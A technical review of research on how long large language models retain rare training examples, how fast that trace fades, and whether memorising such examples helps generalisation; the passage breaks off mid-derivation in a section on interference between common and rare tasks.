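# How long large models retain rare training examples, and whether memorising them helps generalisation

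## Rare examples, memorisation and generalisation: the basic ideas

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by computing how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. Whatever it retains from its training data is stored in its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers that it uses to make these predictions. Some of the data concerns things that come up constantly, such as English grammar or the capital of France, but a great deal of it concerns things that come up only a few times in the whole collection, such as a minor provincial official or a little-used programming library. This report covers two questions about this rare material: how long a trace of it lasts in the parameters while training continues on other text, and whether storing it improves generalisation, the model's performance on cases that were never in the data.

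### How a model trains

Training software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss measures how poor the prediction was. For language models, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0.

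Training then runs in steps. At each step the software takes a batch of texts, averages the loss over all the tokens in it, and computes the gradient: a list that records, for every parameter, how the average loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It then shifts every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, g_t$$

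where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the shift. There is no separate slot for each example. Every text draws on the same parameters, so a step that improves the predictions on one document changes the predictions on others too, sometimes for the worse.

A rare passage carries little weight in such a step. A hundred tokens in a batch of four million make up one part in 40,000 of the average. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect is still measurable. It describes an injection experiment, in which researchers insert new material into the training data at chosen times and track what the model learns from it. The material consisted of invented facts, which the model could not have learned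 elsewhere. After each insertion, the probability of the right words rose over several steps, then fell as training continued on other text. The rise takes several steps because most optimisers, the routines that apply the updates, blend each new gradient with earlier ones. In this experiment, the weight of each gradient shrank by a tenth per step, to about 0.5% of its original value after 50 steps.

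An epoch is one pass through all the training data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a single epoch as a common choice in large runs. While new text was plentiful, there was little reason to repeat any of it, since training on a new page takes no more computing than training on an old one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, reports one epoch of 5.93 trillion tokens, with four million tokens per batch for the model with seven billion parameters. That is nearly 1.5 million steps, with most documents appearing in only one of them.

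This practice is changing because the stock of public human-written text is growing more slowly than developers' demand for it. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a token on its second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens dropped to half after four or five epochs at modest training budgets, and after about ten at the largest budget they tried. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the baseline model's predictions on unseen text got worse after around epoch 16. So even when developers repeat data, a given document appears perhaps a dozen times, with a full pass through everything else in between.

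### The long tail, and how frequency sets the gap

Natural data has a long tail of many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a large share of the total. A standard idealisation is the Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the $i$-th most common item is proportional to $1/i$. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) works through an example with 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 possible items. The ten most common items account for about a quarter of the samples, but about 17% of the samples, some 8,500, are items that appear exactly once. Most of the 50,000 items never appear.

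The tail also exists within categories. Photographs labelled "bird" show many species, in close-up, half hidden in foliage or against the sky. Feldman calls each such group of similar cases a subpopulation, which need not match any category a person would name. A subpopulation with exactly one training example is a singleton. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) similarly describes real-world data as containing rare examples that capture their own sub-concepts.

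The less often an example, fact or task appears in training, the longer the model trains on other material between appearances. An exposure is a training step whose batch contains the item, and the gap is the number of steps between consecutive exposures. If an item appears $n$ times in a run of $T$ steps, the average gap is $T/n$, so an item that appears 50 times in 500,000 steps has an average gap of 10,000 steps. During each gap, the parameters are updated on other material. Retention is the share of the improvement from an exposure that remains after these later updates.

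The gaps vary widely around the average. Developers usually shuffle their data, and if the 50 exposures fall at random, the chance that a gap exceeds $x$ steps is roughly $e^{-x/10{,}000}$. About 37% of gaps are then longer than 10,000 steps and 5% longer than 30,000, while 10% are shorter than about 1,050. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, trained on eight million tokens per batch instead of four million, so the same fact would come up after half as many steps, though after the same amount of text.

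### What comes back at the next exposure

Studies of retention differ in whether they repeat an exact text or a fact in different wording. Chang and colleagues did both, inserting an identical passage ten times, 100 steps apart, in one arm of their experiment and rewording the passage each time in another. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built a larger collection of reworded facts by writing up each of a set of invented events as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts.

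A task can also recur with new instances. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) mixed two artificial tasks into ordinary training text, comparison and modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). Each instance consists of two symbols from a set of 100, followed by the answer, so each task has 10,000 instances. They held out half of the instances for testing.

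Within a single run, the gap for a task can be much shorter than the gap for any one example of it. At the lowest frequency in this experiment, an instance of the task came up about once every ten batches, a gap of about ten steps. A run of roughly 50,000 steps therefore included about 5,000 instances, drawn from a training pool of 5,000, so any particular instance came up about once in the entire run. A forgetting rate measured on repeated passages is a poor guide here, because only the set of symbols and the rule connecting them to the answer recur.

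### What counts as memorising

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Memorization in deep learning* and found no widely adopted definition of memorisation. Much of the research on rare examples uses the word in one of three senses.

Label memorisation applies where each training example comes with a correct answer, or label, such as a photograph tagged "bird". Feldman defines it by comparing two training sets that differ in one example:

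$$\text{mem} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{example included}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{example removed}]$$

Suppose models label a photograph of a penguin correctly in 95% of training runs that include it and in 20% of runs that do not. Its memorisation score is the difference, 0.75, which is above the 0.5 that Feldman suggests as a possible threshold. A photograph of a sparrow in a collection full of sparrows would score near zero, because models could learn to label it correctly from the others.

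Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a training text word for word. The usual test is to give the model the opening of the text and check whether its continuation matches the original. In the mildest sense of memorisation, the model only predicts the text better, with a lower loss, than it would have done without training on it.

Training on a text can lower a model's loss on it without the model memorising any of it verbatim. Hayes and colleagues trained a model of 140 million parameters for one epoch on half of a large pool of texts. They tried to identify that half by comparing the model's loss on each text with the losses of 128 other models trained on different random halves. Of the 1,000 texts they identified most confidently as training data, 713 were, against an expected 500 from guessing. But even the text easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for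 a 90% chance of reproducing it once. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) makes the general point that a text's presence in the training data does not imply that anyone can extract it.

A model can also output a passage verbatim when that exact text was never in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model completed perfectly from their first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them. In the cases they looked up, the researchers found near-duplicates still in the data. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed passage, a model trained on the remaining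 data completed about 1%, and more of these were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A leave-one-out score like Feldman's, applied to text instead of labels, would be close to zero for passages that a model still completes perfectly after their removal.

An image classifier can show label memorisation but not verbatim memorisation. It may label a photograph of a penguin correctly only because that photograph was in its training set, but it cannot reproduce the photograph because it outputs only labels.

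### How far learning carries

Generalisation also has levels, because answering correctly on "new" material can require very different things of a model. The least demanding level is handling a paraphrase. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, one invented passage describes Mars as "historically known for its centralized sub-planet distribution", and a test sentence gives the same information in other words. A model that had stored only the original string of tokens would gain nothing on the reworded version. The researchers also tested whether the model could combine facts from separate sentences of the passage, which proved harder to learn.

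A similar case differs more from a training example than a rewording does. The training data may contain a labelled photograph of a penguin but not the label for a second one, yet the two pictures have enough in common for one to be informative about the other. A rule can apply to cases that differ even more from the training examples. In the comparison task, the 100 symbols have a hidden order, and a model that has learned the order can compare two symbols that never appeared together in training.

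Good performance on the training text doesn't guarantee any of these. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on structured fact sheets about their invented events until the loss was close to zero, yet these models gained less on multiple-choice questions than models trained on the varied documents. The comparison is imperfect because there were far fewer fact sheets and they were repeated many more times in training. Scores also rose on questions about events that the researchers had kept out of training. Part of the improvement must therefore have come from the general style of the fictional material, so a better score doesn't always mean that a model has learned a fact.

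### Two claims that memorising is useful

The ability to memorise training examples evidently does not prevent deep networks from generalising to new ones. Feldman recounts that training methods that succeed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also reach over 90% accuracy on the training images when the labels are completely random and can only be memorised. This fits poorly with the classical view, which treated memorisation and generalisation as opposed. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* illustrates that view with a curve that passes through every data point but predicts new points badly. A network may instead memorise unusual examples without predicting worse on others, which researchers call benign overfitting.

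Feldman claims that memorisation can be useful, which is a stronger claim than that it is harmless. A model that has memorised the label of its only penguin photograph can apply that label to the next penguin, and it needs no general rule about birds to do so. Feldman proves that when the tail of rare cases is long enough, a learner that fails to fit its singletons has a higher error than it could have had.

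Huang and colleagues make a different claim, the accumulation claim. An instance of a rare task leaves a trace, and if enough of the trace survives until the next instance, the next update adds to it. Over many exposures, the traces build up into a rule. They write that memorisation "can support learning abstraction" and present this as in line with Feldman, but the resemblance is fairly loose. Feldman's model treats the training set as a single block, so one appearance of an example is enough and gaps play no part. Accumulation needs at least two exposures and depends on what happens between them. Its benefit is also broader, since a rule for comparison covers all 10,000 pairs, while a stored example of a penguin helps only with penguins. Erasing the stored examples from a finished model would remove Feldman's benefit, but a rule that had already formed should survive.

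Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other. If removing a photograph from the training set lowers accuracy on similar photographs, that supports Feldman's claim but does not show whether traces ever combine into a rule. A model that correctly compares pairs that were never in its training data has learned something general, but that result alone does not show that any stored instance helped with similar cases, or that storing instances was a necessary stage in the learning.

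## What one exposure leaves behind and how fast it fades

The accumulation claim depends on how much of a trace survives from one exposure to the next. Chang and colleagues measured this in 2024 on models with one and seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They recorded the probability of the right words at every training step, so they could see both how much a model gains from an exposure and how quickly it loses that gain.

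### The experiment with invented facts

Chang and colleagues resumed the training of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, from three checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. OLMo's developers had released the checkpoints along with the order of the training data and the state of the optimiser, so anyone could resume training almost exactly as the developers had run it.

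GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote the 120 passages containing the invented facts. Forty appeared in the training data ten times each with identical wording, forty appeared ten times each as paraphrases, and forty appeared only once. Each time, the passage filled part of one sequence in a batch of 2,048 sequences (about 4.2 million tokens). After the insertions ended, ordinary training continued for another 1,500 steps.

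Each passage had fifteen test sentences with the final phrase missing, and the researchers tracked the log probability the model gave to that phrase. Five sentences came straight from the passage, five were rewordings, and five required the model to combine information. For example, one passage mentions embassies on Jupiter's moons in one sentence and the signing of a "Mars–Ganymede Pact" in another. To complete one of the test sentences, the model must name the agreement that came out of diplomacy with Jupiter's moons.

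The measure of immediate gain is the difference between the log probability just before an exposure and its highest value in the next 50 steps. Retention compares a later value with the peak after the last exposure:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{before}}$ is the log probability before the first exposure, $\ell_{\text{peak}}$ is its peak, and $\ell_{\text{peak}+t}$ is its value $t$ steps after the peak. If the three values are −6, −4 and −5, retention is 50%, although the probability itself has dropped by almost two thirds, from 1.8% to 0.7%.

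Because the formula starts from the first exposure and measures time from the last, it describes the combined effect of all ten exposures. The researchers plotted the results for passages inserted once, but reported decay rates only for the two groups with ten exposures.

The gains were largest for exact sentences, smaller for rewordings and smallest for combinations. The first exposure added the most, and later ones each added a smaller, roughly equal amount. The larger model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, but a later checkpoint of the same model gained no more than an earlier one, so more training did not make the model learn new facts faster.

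A model can retain far more from a single exposure when the new text is not batched with millions of other tokens. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) describes models trained directly on a set of study sentences. After one pass, a model with about seven billion parameters could recall some ordinary sentences perfectly. After three passes, most models recalled nearly all the ordinary sentences, and the best could also recall many strings of random words.

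### How fast the gain fades

When Chang and colleagues plotted retention against the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak, the points lay close to a straight line. They write the relation as

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \,\log\!\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

where $a$ is the decay constant. In the seven-billion-parameter model at the middle checkpoint, the constant for exact sentences was 0.25 after duplicates and 0.21 after paraphrases. Extending each line until it reaches zero gives the point at which the whole gain should have vanished. The paper's appendix lists these points as 11.02 and 11.37, in units of "log(Tokens)".

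These numbers fit base-10 logarithms better than natural ones. In base 10, 11.02 stands for about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps, and 11.37 for about 234 billion tokens, or 56,000 steps. With natural logarithms, 11.02 would stand for only about 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of one batch, yet the gain was still visible after more than a thousand batches. The decay constant also fits base 10. A line that loses 0.25 with every tenfold increase in time and reaches zero at 25,000 steps falls below 100% within the first three steps. With natural logarithms, the same line would still be above 100% after 400 steps.

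With base-10 logarithms, the model keeps about 60% of the gain from duplicates after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. The table gives the decay constants for all three kinds of test sentence and shows when the gain is predicted to vanish for each, again for the larger model at the middle checkpoint.

| Test sentence | Decay constant, duplicates | Gain vanishes after (tokens) | Decay constant, paraphrases | Gain vanishes after (tokens) |
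|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.25 | 105 billion | 0.21 | 234 billion |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 95 billion | 0.23 | 87 billion |
| Combined | 0.20 | 209 billion | 0.15 | 759 billion |

The ability to combine facts faded most slowly, but there was also less of it to lose.

Chang and colleagues conclude that models forget duplicated text faster, and suggest this is one reason why removing duplicates from training data improves models. The evidence for faster forgetting is uneven. In the larger model, the difference is clear for exact sentences. Reworded sentences are a better test of whether the model has learned the fact, and for these the two decay constants are close and the predicted lifetimes are slightly longer for duplicates. In the smaller model at the same stage, the gain from paraphrases faded faster, with a decay constant of 0.26 on both exact and reworded sentences, against 0.24 and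 0.22 for duplicates. Its predicted lifetimes for exact sentences were also much shorter than the larger model's, at about 40 billion tokens for duplicates and 13 billion for paraphrases.

At the larger model's last checkpoint, the constant for duplicates and exact sentences was lower, at 0.20, which means slower forgetting. The researchers attribute this to the learning rate, which developers usually reduce during training. When they trained all three checkpoints at the same fixed rate, forgetting was no longer slower at the last one.

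### The learnability threshold

Chang and colleagues use these curves to derive what they call a learnability threshold, the longest gap between exposures at which the gains can still build up. If the gap is longer, the trace of each exposure fades before the next one, and the fact never becomes probable enough for the model to produce it, however long training runs.

Taken at face value, the threshold requires relatively few appearances. In a run as long as Olmo 3's, 5.93 trillion tokens, a fact whose trace lasts 234 billion tokens would need about 25 evenly spaced appearances to keep the gaps between them below the threshold. A fact whose trace lasts 105 billion tokens would need about 56. Many facts in the long tail appear less often than that.

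However, nobody observed the threshold directly. All the repeated exposures were 100 steps apart, far short of 25,000. The researchers followed the forgetting for only about 1,500 steps after the last exposure, and the predicted vanishing points are 17 and 37 times as far out. The line is fitted on a logarithmic scale, so a small error in its slope moves the predicted vanishing point a long way. If the decay constant for duplicates were 0.20 instead of 0.25 from step 1,500 onwards, the trace would last 51,000 steps instead of 25,000.

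The threshold depends even more on the shape of the curve. The paper calls the relation a power law, but its formula is linear in the logarithm of time. Under that formula, the gain falls by the same number of percentage points with every tenfold increase in time, so it must eventually reach zero. Under a power law, it would fall by the same proportion each time and never reach zero, so there would be no such threshold. A power law that matches the line for duplicates at 100 and 1,000 steps differs from it by less than two percentage points between 100 and 1,500 steps, but at 25,000 steps, where the line reaches zero, the power law still leaves about 16% of the gain.

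Chang and colleagues warn that the true threshold may differ from their estimates and probably varies with the type of fact, for example with how many related facts the data contains. Even a sharp threshold would apply to each gap between a fact's appearances, not to the average gap. If a fact appears at random and its average gap is twice the threshold, about 39% of its gaps are still shorter than the threshold.

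The threshold also depends on the batch size. When the researchers cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the model gained more at first, because the inserted passage made up more of each batch, but it also forgot faster. For exact sentences at the middle checkpoint, the decay constant rose to 0.31 in both groups, and the predicted lifetime of the trace fell to about 2.8 billion tokens. For duplicates, that is 37 times shorter than with the large batch.

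Much of this difference comes from measuring in tokens, since the same number of steps covers one sixteenth as many tokens when batches are one sixteenth the size. Counted in steps, the trace from duplicates lasts about 10,700 steps with the smaller batches and 25,000 with the larger ones, a factor of 2.3. The difference is larger for paraphrases, at about 10,500 steps against 56,000. Tokens are still the relevant unit for asking whether a model will learn a fact, because how often the fact appears per billion tokens is a property of the data. The comparison is limited because the researchers tried only one smaller batch size, kept the learning rate the same, and restarted the optimiser from scratch, which made the first steps unstable.

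### How traces add up

A simple recurrence illustrates how much difference retention makes to accumulation. It is an illustration and not a fit to anyone's data. Let $S_n$ be the trace just after the $n$-th exposure, let each exposure add $g$, and let a fraction $r$ of the trace survive each gap:

$$S_{n+1} = r\,S_n + g$$

After many exposures, the trace loses as much in each gap as it gains at each exposure, so it levels off at $g/(1-r)$. For $r = 0.9$ this level is $10g$, and the trace reaches half of it after seven exposures. For $r = 0.1$ it is about $1.1g$, which the trace reaches at the second exposure, so further exposures add almost nothing.

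Suppose the right answer to a question starts with a probability of one in a thousand and each exposure adds $g = 0.5$ to its log probability. To reach a probability of 50%, the trace must grow to about 6.2, or $12.4g$, which requires $r$ to be at least 0.92. With $r = 0.9$, the probability would never rise above about 15%, however many exposures the model had.

A constant $g$ agrees reasonably well with the finding that exposures after the first each added a similar amount, but a constant $r$ conflicts with the logarithmic curve, on which old traces fade more slowly than new ones. Suppose each exposure leaves a separate trace that fades along the line for duplicates, and the traces add up. With a gap of 1,000 steps, the total levels off at about $3.4g$, whereas the recurrence predicts only $1.5g$, using the 35% retention that the same line gives at 1,000 steps. With a gap of 12,500 steps,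 half the supposed threshold, the total is less than $1.1g$, so accumulation almost stops well before the gap reaches the threshold.

If retention followed a power law as slow as the one above, the sum of the old traces would grow without limit, though more and more slowly, however long the gap between exposures. The 1,500 steps of measurements therefore don't show whether there is a limit to what repeated exposures can achieve.

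Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, worked out a more formal version of the recurrence. In their model a pattern has a strength $w$ and a target value $\theta$. At each step there is a probability $p$ that the pattern appears, and if it does, $w$ moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the target. A fraction $d$ of the strength then decays, whether the pattern has appeared or not. The expected strength settles at

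$$w^* = \frac{(1-d)\,\eta\,p}{d + (1-d)\,\eta\,p}\;\theta$$

This formula has no frequency cut-off. A pattern reaches half its target when $(1-d)\eta p = d$, where reinforcement and decay are equally strong. A pattern ten times as frequent reaches 91% of the target, and one a tenth as frequent reaches 9%. Rare patterns end up weak, but any increase in frequency strengthens them a little. Because the model assumes exponential decay, a pattern's strength also levels off, so beyond a certain point longer training doesn't help a rare pattern.

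In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) measured how much repetition it takes to get a fact into a model. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and inserted paraphrases of four of the invented passages from Chang and colleagues. Every 1,000 steps, a control program checked the probability the model gave the right answers, and inserted more text if it was below a slowly rising target and less if it was above. By the end, the probability was 0.05, short of the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the questions about the passages correctly. This took about 26 million tokens of inserted text, or roughly 0.003% of the training data per passage. That is a lot of repetition for four short texts, although paraphrases by a small language model may be less informative than natural writing about a subject.

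### Other forgetting curves

Bordt and Pawelczyk also measured the effect of a single exposure. In the same training run, they replaced nine batches with different text of the same general kind, one after every 10% of the run. They then compared the model's loss on these batches with that of a model that had received essentially the same training without them. This is a better baseline than the one Chang and colleagues used, because a model's predictions on a text can change even if it has never seen that text.

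The loss on a batch fell immediately and reached its lowest point about 25 steps later. It then rose, steeply at first, to the level of the model that had never seen the batch. By this measure, one exposure to ordinary text had no detectable lasting effect. However, an average over a whole batch could hide a few passages that the model remembers, and most ordinary text contains little for a model to remember.

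The effect of examples repeated many times lasted longer. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted questions from standard tests and their answers into an early part of the training data, between roughly 30 and 60 billion tokens. Questions repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance at the end of training, about 150 billion tokens later. The effect had disappeared for questions repeated 12 or 36 times but was significant for those repeated only four times, which the researchers attributed to differences between the groups of questions. *Hubble* (2025) reports a similar rise and decay for passages inserted 256 times.

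*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) counts an example as forgotten when a privacy attack, run a given number of steps after the model last trained on that example, does no better than a chosen success rate. For image classifiers, the attack tries to determine whether a given picture was in the training data. The researchers inserted unusual pictures into a single batch while training an ImageNet classifier. When the batch contained ten copies of each picture, the attack's precision (the share of the pictures it flags that were in training) took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70%. With one copy, it was already below 70% after 200 steps.

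Researchers planted canaries in the training data of speech and language models. Canaries are made-up texts that an attacker tries to pick out of a large set of similar candidates. The attacker's score rises by one each time the true canary's rank number halves. In a speech recognition model that had trained on each canary 20 times, the score dropped from 14.0 to 5.6 over the first 10,000 steps without them, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. Over the next 40,000 steps it fell only to about 2, slightly above the level for canaries the model had never seen. In a language model with 110 million parameters, the score fell from about 2 to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps.

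These curves all change quickly at first and then slowly, but their timescales are not comparable. Log probability, a batch's average loss and an attacker's precision are different quantities, and one test may stop detecting the trace while another still picks it up. For instance, Jagielski and colleagues found that models took longer to forget examples they had seen more often. This may be partly because attacks on these examples are more successful to begin with, so their success has further to fall before the attack fails, even if the examples lose the same share of the trace per step. The curves also don't establish the mathematical form of forgetting, which is exponential in simplified models with a single neuron.

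### Whether a forgotten example is gone

All of these tests look for an effect on the model's outputs. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a paper on privacy risks from fine-tuning (further training a finished model on a smaller dataset), notes that failing to recover information shows neither that training has deleted it nor that the model still stores it intact.

Jagielski and colleagues showed that a trace of a training example can survive even when the usual tests don't detect it. They trained a simple image classifier with a fixed batch order and gave the attacker full knowledge of the data and the order. The attacker could then rerun the training with and without the example and check which version matched the finished model. For examples seen early in training, this worked 97% of the time even after 95 epochs. For an attacker who did not know the order, the trace faded as usual. In this sense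 an update almost never disappears completely, since the parameters would have been slightly different without it. But a difference that can be found only by rerunning the training is unlikely to help the model answer a question.

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tested two language models, with one and seven billion parameters, on complex passages that each model had apparently seen only once, early in training. At a series of later checkpoints, they gave the model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted how many edits were needed to turn its continuation into the true next 64 tokens. The models never reproduced the vast majority of the passages. For the rest, the number of edits rose and fell between checkpoints without any overall trend. Some passages that a model could not reproduce at one checkpoint came out almost word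 for word several thousand steps later, even though the model had not seen them again.

The researchers suspected that these passages had been in the parameters all along and that further training merely acted on them like random noise. To test this, they added a small random number to every parameter of the early checkpoint, repeated this 200 times, and kept the best continuation for each passage. This recovered many of the passages that would reappear later, but not those that the model never reproduced or had not yet seen. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model did not recover the hidden passages. They also had a lower loss than the others, so the model's ordinary predictions already showed some sign of them.

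This evidence is hard to interpret because Duan and colleagues chose hidden passages that the model later reproduced, which favours text that is easy to reproduce for any reason. They excluded passages that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text, but this leaves near-duplicates, which Liu and colleagues showed can be enough for a model to complete a passage it has never seen. The published examples include a website disclaimer and an automatic reply from a chat bot in a support channel for the Ubuntu operating system. At one checkpoint, the model's version of the bot's reply added an instruction for joining a channel, which suggests that other versions of the message were in the training data. Training a second model without the passages would show how much of the effect comes from the single exposure.

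The result is compatible with the steep average forgetting curves that Chang and colleagues found, because a model can lose most of what it gains from most passages and still remember a few passages for a long time.

*Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) found that training also leaves a lasting trace of when a model learned something. The researchers fine-tuned a model of about one billion parameters on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about famous people whose names had been replaced with made-up ones. A simple classifier was then trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. The classifier could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names it had not been trained on. The model was then trained for another 30 epochs on all six sets mixed together,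 which did not require the model to distinguish them. A newly trained classifier still reached about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

This shows that information about when the model learned something can outlast long training on other examples, but not that the facts themselves do, because the classifier only has to recover the order of training. The trace was much weaker for individual examples. When the researchers split the facts about each person across two stages and tried to tell from the activations which stage a particular question had appeared in, accuracy was about 60%, and it fell to chance after mixed training.

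Weak traces of this kind can still be detectable across many examples. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a test for whether one language model derives from another. It correlates the order of the original model's training data with the probabilities that the suspected derivative gives to the same texts. The test works even after the derivative is fine-tuned further, so some record of the training order must survive the fine-tuning. Each text contributes very little to the correlation, and most would be uninformative on their own.

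A hidden trace contributes to accumulation only if the next exposure can build on it. One way to test this is to wait until the visible gain from a fact has disappeared, show the model the fact again, and check whether it learns faster than a model seeing the fact for the first time. Chang and colleagues saw no such speed-up in their experiment, where the first exposure brought the largest gain. But the exposures were only 100 steps apart, so much of the earlier gain was still visible each time.

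## Why training on common data overwrites rare data

Each update lowers the loss on the current batch, and nothing in ordinary training preserves what the model learned from earlier batches. If most batches contain common material, the updates for that material can undo what the model learned from a rare example, which researchers call interference. Huang and colleagues built a small mathematical model to explain why interference does more damage in narrow networks than in wide ones. A network's width is the number of units in its layers, and in their model it determines how many features, or separate pieces of information about the input, the network can hold at once.

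### A mixture of tasks competing for space

The model is a mixture of $K$ regression tasks, in which each answer is a number. Task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data. The input is a long list of random numbers, and each task's correct answers depend only on certain weighted sums of them, called the task's features. Feature $j$ of task $k$ has a strength $\lambda_{k,j}$, equal to the loss on that task from ignoring the feature. Features of different tasks are orthogonal (at right angles), so the value of one gives no information about another.

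The learner has a shared encoder, which compresses the input to $N$ numbers, where $N$ is the width, and a separate decoder for each task, which turns those numbers into an answer. Both parts are linear, meaning they only compute weighted sums. A decoder cannot recover a feature that the encoder has dropped, so the features of all the tasks compete for space in the same $N$ numbers.

With the best possible decoders, the loss on a task is the total strength of its missing features. The loss on the whole mixture weights each task by its frequency, so dropping feature $j$ of task $k$ costs

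$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility. They prove that the best encoder of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility (Theorem 3), and that storing blends of features does no better.

Suppose a common task has five features, with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25, and a rare task has a single feature of strength 1. The table gives the utilities when the rare task makes up 5% or 12% of the data.

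| Feature | Strength | Utility, rare task at 5% | Utility, rare task at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, first | 1 | 0.950 | 0.880 |
| Common, second | 1/4 | 0.238 | 0.220 |
| Common, third | 1/9 | 0.106 | 0.098 |
| Common, fourth | 1/16 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Common, fifth | 1/25 | 0.038 | 0.035 |
| Rare | 1 | 0.050 | 0.120 |

When the rare task makes up 5% of the data, its feature ranks fifth, so the best encoder keeps that feature only if the width is at least five. At 12%, the feature ranks third, and a width of three is enough. It would rank second only if the task made up more than 20% of the data.

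The rare task needs a width of only one. An encoder of width four could hold it by dropping the fourth common feature, but this would raise the total loss from 0.088 to 0.097. Minimising the total loss therefore means failing the rare task completely to avoid a slightly worse result on the common one. A small change in the data would reverse this, because the rare task's feature belongs in the best encoder of width four once the task makes up more than 1/17 of the mixture, or about 5.9%.

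Huang and colleagues checked the ranking rule by training encoders on 32 tasks. In the simplest version, every task had one feature of equal strength, so the theory predicts that the tenth most common task needs a width of ten and the twentieth a width of twenty. They trained encoders at 17 widths between 1 and 64, and the results matched the prediction as closely as the spacing of the widths allowed. In other runs, the rarer tasks were also more complex, with their signal spread over more features. Utility still predicted the loss in these runs, but frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, because an encoder could learn a fairly strong feature of a rare task before a weak feature of a more common one.

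### When common tasks leave room

The ranking rule describes the best encoder but not how training reaches it. For that, Huang and colleagues look at the gradient from the common tasks. It acts only through the part of the common signal that the encoder misses. Call the total utility of that part the residual, $\delta_F$. Theorem 4 puts a ceiling on the size of the gradient:

$$\|G_F\| \le 2\sqrt{\lambda_1 \, \delta_F}$$

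Here $\lambda_1$ is the highest utility among the common features. In the example with the rare task at 5%, an encoder that holds the two strongest common features has a residual of 0.203, and the ceiling is 0.88. With four common features, the residual is 0.038 and the ceiling is 0.38. With all five, both are zero. Corollary 5 shows that a sufficiently wide encoder can bring the residual down to any level, however small. When the residual is small, common-task updates are weak, and the remaining width is free for rare tasks.

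At the best encoder for the common tasks, the average common-task gradient is exactly zero at any width, because no small change to the encoder would help those tasks. This holds even at a width of two, where the ceiling is 0.88, so the ceiling alone does not explain why narrow encoders forget. Narrow and wide encoders behave differently only after a rare example has moved them away from that point, when training on the common tasks moves them back.

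Proposition 6 deals with this case. Start from the best encoder for the common tasks and turn its weakest direction through a small angle $\theta$ towards the rare feature. The total loss changes by

$$\Delta L = (\mu_N - \pi_r \lambda_r)\,\sin^2\theta$$

where $\mu_N$ is the utility of the weakest common feature the encoder holds and $\pi_r \lambda_r$ is the utility of the rare feature. If the rare feature has the lower utility, the turn raises the loss and later updates reverse it. If it has the higher utility, training keeps turning the encoder until the rare feature has taken the place.

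In the example at 5%, an encoder of width four captures 97% of the common task's signal but leaves out the rare feature (0.050), which ranks below the fourth common feature (0.059). A common task can therefore take up the encoder's full width even when it is almost perfectly fitted. An encoder of width five represents the rare feature instead of the fifth common feature (0.038). The encoder needs a width of six to represent them all.

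### How fast the trace shrinks

The simplest case has one neuron, so $N = 1$, and two tasks with one feature each, both of strength 1. The neuron points in some direction at an angle $\theta$ from the common feature, with the rare feature at 90 degrees. The loss is $\sin^2\theta$ on the common task and $\cos^2\theta$ on the rare one. The slope of $\sin^2\theta$ is $\sin 2\theta$, so an update on the common task with learning rate $\eta$ changes the angle to

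$$\theta - \eta \sin 2\theta \approx (1 - 2\eta)\,\theta$$

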